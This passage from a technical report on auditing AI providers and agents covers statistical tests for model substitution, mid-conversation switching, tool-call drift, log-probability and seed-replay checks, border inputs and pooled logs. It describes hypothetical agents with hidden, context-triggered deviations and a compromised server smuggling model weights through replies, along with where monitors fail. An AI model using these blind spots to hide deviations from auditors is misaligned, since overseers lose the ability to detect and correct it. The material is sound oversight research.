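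They built 200 logs of 300 replies for each setting from real replies by the two Qwen3 models. The method ruled out an honest provider after a median of 16 replies at 10% substitution and 5 replies at 30%. A betting version of IRIS's interval needed 73 and 21 replies. After 300 replies, the method's range was on average 9 percentage points wide at 10% substitution and 16 points wide at 30%. An IRIS interval designed to be checked only once was narrower, at 6 and 8 points. But when the auditor checked it after every reply, it missed the true fraction at some point in up to 70% of logs.

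These waits follow the linear law closely. On the eight-digit prompt, the median was 30 replies at 5% substitution, 15 at 10%, 8 at 20% and 3 at 50%. An auditor who knew the true fraction in advance would have needed only 7 replies at 10% and 2 at 30%, which are the median waits for the first substituted reply. One substituted reply can be enough because K is 10, so E can reach 11, which is above the threshold of 10. A stricter auditor would have to wait longer than expected from the divergence, because each reply can add at most ln 11, or 2.4 nats, and reaching 13.8 nats therefore takes at least six substituted replies. Simulating more replies per step would raise the 2.4-nat limit.

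The range also assumes that both models are known. If the provider uses a third model, the scores have little power to show that neither candidate fits.

### When the model changes in mid-conversation

The audits so far treat every reply as independent. In a long conversation, the provider could switch from the claimed model to a cheaper one partway through. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that the cheaper model's replies come to resemble the claimed model's, because a language model tends to imitate the style of the conversation it continues. Customers resend the whole history with each request, so later turns use more input tokens. The last four turns of an eight-turn conversation accounted for 79% of the input tokens, and switching after the fourth turn saved 52% to 61% of the bill.

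Tian trained classifiers to recognise which model wrote a text and set the threshold at a nominal 5% false accusation rate. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash replaced Claude Sonnet 5.5 from the start of a conversation, a classifier detected it in 97% of fifth-turn replies. When the switch happened at the fifth turn, detection fell to 72%. With Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, as the replacement, detection fell from 87% to 54%. When the claimed model was GPT-6.1 Sol, detection of DeepSeek fell only from 98% to 92%. The drop was mainly due to the style of the claimed model's earlier turns. Paraphrasing those turns removed much of the effect, and rewriting them in a third model's style made the new replies more like that model's.

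Random-number prompts still caught the substitutes after the switch, but they also flagged honest providers, because the reference replies came from fresh conversations and a model's answers change over a long one. Gemma chose 3 as its "random" digit in 94% of fresh conversations, but later in a conversation it chose 7 in 77% of cases. With a threshold set on fresh conversations, the test flagged honest Gemma every time and honest Sonnet 28% of the time. The MMD test rejected each of the nine honest models Tian tried in at least 55% of runs.

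Comparing replies with the wrong context causes both failures. The likelihood ratio in the earlier sections avoids them because it uses the probability of each action given everything before it. An auditor without access to the model's probabilities can approximate this by sampling. Tian's test, LINEUP, sends the actual conversation so far to the official service several times and ranks the provider's reply among the official replies. If the provider is honest, every rank is equally likely. The auditor combines the ranks from several turns. On two commercial models, the test wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest providers and caught 81% of substitutes after four turns. It used 16 reference replies, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

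Each rank provides little evidence, though. With four reference replies per turn, the provider's reply comes last by chance one time in five, so one turn provides at most ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. Even if a substitute model's reply came last every time, the audit would need nine turns to bring the false accusation rate below one in a million.

### Tool calls and targeted deviations

An auditor can also test an agent's actions instead of its text. AgentProv, by Wang and colleagues, compares the distribution of an agent's tool calls with the claimed model's. It uses MMD with a *permutation test*, which repeatedly shuffles the two sets of calls together and counts how often a random split looks as different as the real one. As the first section showed, an added system prompt affects tool choices less than wording, but a choice among a few tools can carry less evidence than a long reply. If the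 claimed model passes 10% of its requests to a human and a substitute passes 20%, the divergence is 0.044 nats per call, and the auditor needs at least 273 calls. According to Tian, AgentProv uses a reference that ignores the conversation's history, so it may be vulnerable to the drift that caused errors with the random-number prompts.

Its evidence, like that of the other audits, concerns whole models. A substitute model differs from the claimed one in nearly every context, so almost any prompt can reveal it. A targeted deviation can leave the model unchanged outside the targeted contexts. If the purchasing agent misbehaves only when supplier C sends a quote, a million of its random digits provide no evidence of this. The rank test's alternative hypothesis includes a difference on a single prompt, but the test can detect that difference only if the auditor sends that prompt.

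The scaling laws carry over better than the numbers of replies. The smallest fraction in these experiments was 5%, while the rare context from the earlier table comes up once in 100,000 actions, 5,000 times less often. If each deviation there were as conspicuous as a tell, linear scaling would turn IRIS's 64 replies at 5% into about 320,000, the same order as the 242,000 to 532,000 in that table. If the deviations had to be distinguished from honest variation, the scaling would be quadratic. *API-TAIL* caught about half of the endpoints serving the Gemma sibling with 400 requests at 5%, which would become 10 billion. Nobody has tested either law over this range, and a floor like the one in *API-TAIL* could make even 10 billion requests useless.

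Targeted deviations may also come in bursts, since one conversation can stay in the same unusual context for many steps. Zhang and colleagues simulated a provider that substituted 30% of its replies, either independently or in runs. With 80 replies, the detection rate was 100% for independent substitutions, 97% for runs of about 4 replies and 77% for runs of about 16. The average amount of evidence was the same, but longer runs are fewer and farther apart, so a log is more likely to miss them all.

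## What makes the same deviation show up sooner?

An auditor can detect the same deviation from a shorter log when each action provides more evidence, which depends on what the log records, what the auditor asks and what the provider promises. A simple test needs about 91,000 orders to detect a tilt from 50% to 51%, but only about 230 if the log includes the agent's random numbers and the auditor can replay the model exactly. If a deviation is confined to one context in 100,000, an auditor who guesses the context can detect it with three queries instead of 532,000 actions. Most of these improvements require the provider's cooperation, and an auditor with no idea which context matters still has to wait until it comes up.

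### Fuller records

Many logs contain an agent's tool calls but not the text it wrote along the way. Such a log can never carry more evidence than the full one. This is the *data-processing inequality*, and the merging of outcomes in earlier sections was a special case of it. The chain rule proves it:

D(full log) = D(tool calls) + E_Q[D(text given the tool calls)]

The last term is an average of divergences, so it is never negative. It is exactly what the auditor loses by not reading the text.

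Suppose the purchasing agent gives supplier A 51% of its orders instead of 50%. This provides 0.0002 nats per order, so the log needs at least 60,500 orders to show the deviation. If the agent also cites fast delivery for 30% of its orders to A, when the claimed policy would do so for 20%, the stated reasons add 0.028 nats per order to A, or 0.0144 nats per order on average. Including them reduces the minimum log length to about 830 orders.

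The inequality compares the best possible tests, which use full knowledge of both policies. An auditor who doesn't know how the deviating agent would write has many more unknowns to learn from the text, which takes more evidence. But the auditor can always ignore the text, so the fuller log is never worse.

The inequality also covers reductions that involve chance, such as drawing an action from the policy's probabilities, so a log of those probabilities carries at least as much evidence as a log of actions. If the model computed its probabilities exactly, one order would expose the tilt, because the log would contain 0.51 instead of the claimed 0.50. In practice, the reported probabilities vary slightly between runs. If the logarithm of a probability has a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs, the tilt provides 0.078 nats per order, and the auditor needs about 230 orders instead of 91,000.

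*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) builds an audit on this principle. Some providers return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The auditor sends the prompt "x" ten times, asking for one token of output each time, and later repeats the process. They then average each token's log-probability on each occasion and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. Finally, they run a permutation test on the 20 results, like AgentProv's, to judge whether this difference is too large to be due to chance.

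To measure how small a change the test can detect, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models. They trained some further on 1 to 512 examples and damaged others by deleting weights or adding random noise. They report the *AUC*, the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen altered model a higher score than an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

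| Test | AUC over all alterations | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD test on whole replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The log-probability test detected models after a single training step, but an AUC gives little information about performance at the strict error rates used in this report. Twenty results can be split into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, and swapping the groups gives a difference of the same size. The test's false accusation rate therefore can't go below about 1 in 92,000. Twelve results in each group would be enough to reach one in a million.

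That calculation assumes that honest fluctuations look the same on both occasions. Chauvin and colleagues didn't rely on that assumption when they monitored 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months. They flagged a change only when the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Nobody has confirmed these changes. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

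The method works on fewer endpoints than text-only audits do, because only 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. It also did not work well on LoRA, a form of further training that adjusts a small set of added parameters. One LoRA step moved the weights of the smallest model about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step. Because the method compares an endpoint only with its own past, it can't expose a deviation that was already present at the first reading.

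A provider could go beyond probabilities and record *activations*, the numbers that a model computes internally on the way to its scores. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and the auditor both compress the activations with the same random projection and measure the distance between the results. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC of 0.9997. Detecting a subtler change with an AUC of 0.999 required only 0.3 to 7 bytes per token. An auditor can use these records to check that the claimed model processed the text, but not that it chose the text, so a faulty sampler that tilted the orders toward A would leave them unchanged.

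### Recorded randomness

To sample tokens, a computer generates random numbers from a starting number, the *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual samplers. One divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, each as long as one token's probability, and picks the token whose interval contains a random number u. The other, the *Gumbel-max* method, adds random noise to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Both pick each token with its proper probability, and once the seed is fixed, so is the token they pick.

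Suppose the purchasing agent's claimed policy is to order from A whenever u is below 0.5 and from B otherwise. If the log records u = 0.507 at some step, that policy requires an order from B. An agent tilted to 51% orders from A instead, so an auditor with the seed can see which individual orders are wrong.

A tilted agent that uses the recorded random numbers differs from the claimed policy in 1% of its orders, so there is a 90% chance of a mismatch within about 230. More generally, the share of mismatches is at least the total variation distance between the two policies, here called d. If two agents choose differently in only a fraction m of cases, the probabilities they give to any set of actions can't differ by more than m. The auditor therefore needs at most about

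ln(1/β) / d

actions, where β is the miss rate. The table applies this to the four deviations from the earlier section, with a miss rate of 10%.

| Deviation | Simple test without the seed | With the seed and exact replay |
|---|---|---|
| Slight tilt: a 50% choice becomes 51% | 91,000 | 230 |
| Missing action: claimed at one in 1,000, never taken | 13,800 | 2,300 |
| Extra action: claimed at one in a million, taken once in 10,000 | 66,800 | 23,300 |
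| Rare context: one in 100,000 | 532,000 | 232,000 |

Replay helps most with slight tilts, because halving the tilt now doubles the wait instead of quadrupling it. Omissions also become easy to see, since the replay identifies the request that should have gone to a human buyer. For the rare context, replay removes only the wait for the second and third visits, so the auditor still has to wait for the first.

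If seeds are published, a supplier with a copy of the model could predict the agent's next order. Backes, Druschel and colleagues (2009) solved this problem for distributed computer systems in *CSAR*. Their technique generates a pseudo-random sequence together with a proof that every value so far is correct, while future values stay unpredictable. The seed also has to be fixed before the agent acts, because a seed supplied afterwards proves nothing. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified audits of AI agents, logs the seed and a code identifying the model, and cites *CSAR* as the source of these fields. It also notes that an older replay system could not flag flawed software that was executed faithfully. Likewise, replaying an agent can show that it followed its claimed policy but not that the policy is harmless.

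### Numerical noise

Exact replay is hard to achieve. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and a graphics processor (GPU) changes the order depending on how many requests it is handling. When two tokens have nearly equal totals, that small difference can change which one the model outputs. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different replies, even at temperature zero, which removes random sampling. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), repeated runs with the same seed matched token for token in 16 of 20 cases.

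A provider can remove this noise by fixing everything that causes it. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that fixes the GPU type, software versions, decoding settings and seed for each request. According to the company, any honest rerun then gives identical output, so a single honest checker can detect fraud by comparing bytes. This guarantee assumes that every rerun uses the same type of GPU.

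Token-DiFR, the main method in Karvonen and colleagues' paper, tolerates the noise instead. The auditor feeds the agent's whole output into a trusted copy of the model and checks each token given the ones before it, so one mismatch doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. This takes a single pass through the model, whereas the rank test needs about 100 reference replies for each prompt. For a chosen token t and the token t̂ that the trusted copy would have chosen, the score is

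gap = [z(t̂) + T·g(t̂)] − [z(t) + T·g(t)]

Here z is the model's score for a token, T is the temperature and g is the noise generated from the seed. The gap is zero when the tokens match. It is small when rounding has changed the choice between two nearly tied tokens, and usually larger when the provider has run a different model. The auditor caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those of honest runs.

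On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC of 0.9993 after 300 tokens. The AUC restricted to false accusation rates below 1% was 0.977 after 300 tokens and 1.0000 after 1,000. An auditor without the seed can use the average improbability of the tokens instead, but Karvonen and colleagues found that this takes 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect changes such as quantization.

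A mismatch is stronger evidence of deviation when honest runs rarely mismatch. The 4-bit model chose the same token as the trusted copy 93% of the time, because most tokens are predictable enough that a slightly degraded model still chooses them. The table compares this match rate with that of honest runs of the full model. The last two columns are rough because they are calculated from rounded published match rates and use only whether the tokens match.

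| How the honest run differs from the auditor's copy | Tokens that match | Evidence from 4-bit model, nats per token | Minimum log length, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of GPU, same software | about 99.9% | 0.23 | 52 |
| Model split across four GPUs | 98% | 0.039 | 310 |
| Different type of GPU | 97% | 0.020 | 600 |
| Different inference software | 95% | 0.004 | 3,200 |

An auditor who has to accept all of these setups as honest needs about 60 times as many tokens as one whose equipment matches the provider's. Karvonen and colleagues left the last setup out of their main comparison because they decided it differed too much to count as noise. Even without that setup, the method couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 for this model after 10,000 tokens, while a few thousand were enough with identical equipment. Weighting the largest gaps more heavily also helped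 detect a simulated bug that affected only 1% of tokens.

Seed replay also limits what an undetected deviation can achieve. Rinberg and colleagues consider a compromised server that hides stolen model weights in ordinary replies. Hiding data requires tokens that the seed wouldn't have produced, so replay keeps the amount hidden below 0.5% of what the server could otherwise hide. By their estimate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

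An auditor needs the model's weights, its sampling code and synchronized seeds to use Token-DiFR on normal traffic. No seed is needed at temperature zero, so Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at that temperature to each of five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Two providers' results agreed with what they advertised, and the other three diverged more. Two of those three used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. The check doesn't cover how the providers answer requests at other temperatures.

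### Choosing the questions

An auditor who suspects that an agent misbehaves in a particular context can recreate that context with a mock request instead of waiting for it to occur. In the earlier example, the agent misbehaves in one context per 100,000, and each visit provides 5 nats of evidence, so three mock requests provide 15 nats. This only works if each mock request reproduces everything the agent would see in the real case.

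With several suspicions, the best question depends on the answers so far. The statistician Herman Chernoff described a general strategy in 1959. After each result, the experimenter runs the experiment expected to yield the most evidence for the explanation that currently fits best over its rivals. Chernoff proved that when observations take so little effort that very low error rates are worth reaching, no other strategy has a lower expected total of effort and harm from errors, to a first approximation.

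Suppose the auditor has a list of 1,000 contexts, one of which may trigger the misbehaviour. Checking that many contexts adds 6.9 nats to the threshold, so the auditor needs five odd replies from the same context instead of three. Querying every context five times would take 5,000 queries. Repeating a query only after an odd reply takes at most about 1,010, because the claimed policy produces an odd reply only about once in 150 queries. About seven contexts will therefore give an odd reply by chance, and nearly all of them will give a normal one when queried again.

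The choice of question matters for detecting a substitute model too. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by asking for a random number between 1 and 100, because the distribution of answers is stable and differs from model to model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, worked out which questions are most sensitive to a small change in a model. If a change alters each token's score by a small amount Δ, the divergence at temperature T is about

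D ≈ Var(Δ) / (2T²)

where the variance is over the claimed probabilities of the tokens. Lowering the temperature divides by a smaller number, but it also concentrates the probability on the top token, and the variance shrinks to zero. The second effect normally wins by far. It doesn't occur when two tokens tie for the highest score, because each keeps a probability of one half at any temperature. The researchers call prompts that produce such ties *border inputs*.

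The table shows the minimum number of replies needed to detect a change that moves the scores of the two leading tokens apart by 0.02. It assumes that only these two tokens matter.

| Temperature | The two tokens tied | One token led by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 242,000 | about 310,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,400 | more than 10 million |
| 0.01 | 37 | more than 10^43 |

Rounding and numerical noise make exact ties common enough in practice, though in theory they should almost never happen. To find them, the auditor sends short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer as border inputs. On 131 commercial endpoints, this worked for 73% to 78%, depending on the number of prompts tried and the kinds of query allowed. The auditor then collects 50 replies to each border input as a reference and later checks whether new replies have the same distribution.

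If the original model chooses each of two tokens half the time and the changed model always chooses one of them, an auditor can simply report a change when one sample contains a token that the other lacks. With 22 replies in each sample, both error rates are below one in a million. With only three new replies, an unchanged model would give the same answer all three times in a quarter of cases, which could look like a change. The researchers therefore averaged the differences over five prompts. This gave an AUC of 0.9 on altered versions of nine open models, compared with 0.61 for the next best text-only test. When the alteration was a single step of further training, the AUC was 0.87. Hourly checks with this method cost about $2.20 a year.

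In 23 days of daily checks on 53 commercial endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes on eight. One provider, Together AI, confirms one of them in its public changelog, which says it redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Border inputs partly carry over between providers of the same model but hardly at all between different models, so the auditor has to search for new ones for each model. Like the log-probability test, the border-input test shows that a model has changed but not what the change does.

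### When there is nothing to suspect

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular trigger can only send varied queries and hope that one hits it. If a fraction f of the queries hit the trigger, the first hit comes after 1/f queries on average, and the auditor needs about 2.3/f queries for a 90% chance of at least one hit. The same formulas apply to a rare context in an ordinary log.

The fraction f now refers to the auditor's own queries instead of ordinary traffic, so the auditor has some control over it. Requests with unusual amounts or new suppliers may hit a trigger far more often than routine ones. Trying a finite list of possibilities without repeats halves the average wait. But if the trigger is one particular eight-digit order number, an auditor who sends one query per second and never repeats one still needs almost three years for a 90% chance of hitting it. Cryptographic results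 also show that some hidden behaviours can't be found by any efficient querying method.

If the behaviour came from further training, fuller records may let the auditor notice that the model has changed without hitting the trigger. Training usually changes all of a model's weights, so the log-probability test could detect training on unrelated conversations with a one-letter prompt. However, Chauvin and colleagues didn't test models trained to have hidden triggers, and the method would miss behaviour that was already present when the auditor took the reference sample.

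### Narrower promises

The provider can also make deviations detectable sooner by claiming a stricter policy. If the claimed policy never takes some action, a single occurrence proves a deviation. The table compares this with a claim that the agent takes the action once in a million steps. The middle column gives the minimum number of steps needed to limit false accusations to one in a million and misses to one in ten, and the last column gives the number needed for a 90% chance of seeing the action at least once.

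| Actual rate, per million steps | Claimed rate one in a million | Claimed never |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33,500 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 863,000 | 230,000 |
| 2 | 31 million | 1.2 million |
| 1.1 | 2.5 billion | 2.1 million |

The prohibition helps most when the actual rate is close to the one the provider would otherwise have claimed, because the auditor no longer has to distinguish a small excess from legitimate occurrences. If the auditor checks after every action, the agent can also commit only one forbidden act before the auditor has proof. Even one order that empties the company's account is unacceptable, so the company also needs software that blocks such orders.

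A forbidden action is proof of deviation only if an honest agent never takes it. Truncated sampling, which the first section gave as a source of zero probabilities, doesn't quite meet this condition, because numerical noise can move a token near the cut-off to either side of it. Karvonen and colleagues replayed honest runs of models that sampled from at most their 50 most probable tokens. Depending on the model and equipment, the trusted copy's filter excluded between 0.01% and 0.24% of the tokens the model had chosen. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.05% of tokens were forbidden in honest runs and 0.9% in 4-bit runs, so each forbidden token provides about 2.9 nats of evidence instead of proof. A rule about whole actions, such as a ban on orders from supplier C, is safer if ordinary software outside the model enforces it, since rounding inside the model can't break it.

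Prohibitions also make an agent less flexible. Suppose a company gets 1,000 requests a day and its agent may never place an order above €10,000. If one request in 1,000 legitimately calls for a larger order, a human buyer has to handle one request a day. If the limit is so low that one request in ten exceeds it, the human has to handle 100 a day, and the agent is much less useful. Absolute bans therefore sacrifice the least when the banned actions are rare and harmful. These are also the actions that take longest to check if the provider only claims that they are unlikely. A conditional ban, such as the earlier rule that a human buyer handles every request above a spending limit, keeps more flexibility and is just as easy to check.

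Providers can also promise more specific settings, which reduces the honest variation that a deviation has to stand out from. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers of open models adopt a standard sampling procedure, which they expect to add little overhead because sampling is a small part of the computation. Alves and colleagues also fix the hardware, which removes more noise but requires the provider to make a new promise whenever it changes its equipment.

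### Pooling the logs of identical agents

If a provider runs many copies of an agent with the same policy, evidence from all of them adds up, so they reach the required number of actions sooner. The deviation in the rare context from the earlier table takes 532,000 actions to detect. One agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need almost a year and a half, while 1,000 such agents would need about 13 hours.

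Pooling also reduces the total harm. An agent that commits a rare harmful act 100 times as often as it claims does so 4.4 times on average before a continuous test flags it. If the auditor tests 1,000 copies separately and stops each one only when it is flagged, the copies commit about 4,400 of these acts in total, compared with about 4.4 if the auditor pools their logs.

All of this assumes that the copies deviate together. Suppose one copy in 1,000 takes the extra action once in 10,000 steps, and the other 999 follow the claimed policy. Each time every copy takes one action, the deviating copy adds 0.00036 nats to the pooled evidence on average, but the compliant copies together subtract about 0.094, so the total keeps falling. To catch a single deviating copy as well, the auditor can split the initial stake. Half goes on the hypothesis that all copies deviate, and the other half is spread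 evenly over the 1,000 hypotheses that one particular copy deviates. The split reduces the evidence by 0.7 nats if all copies deviate and by 7.6 nats if only one does. The auditor would then accuse the deviating copy after about 59,000 of its own actions instead of 38,000, and the probability of any false accusation across the whole fleet would still be at most one in a million.
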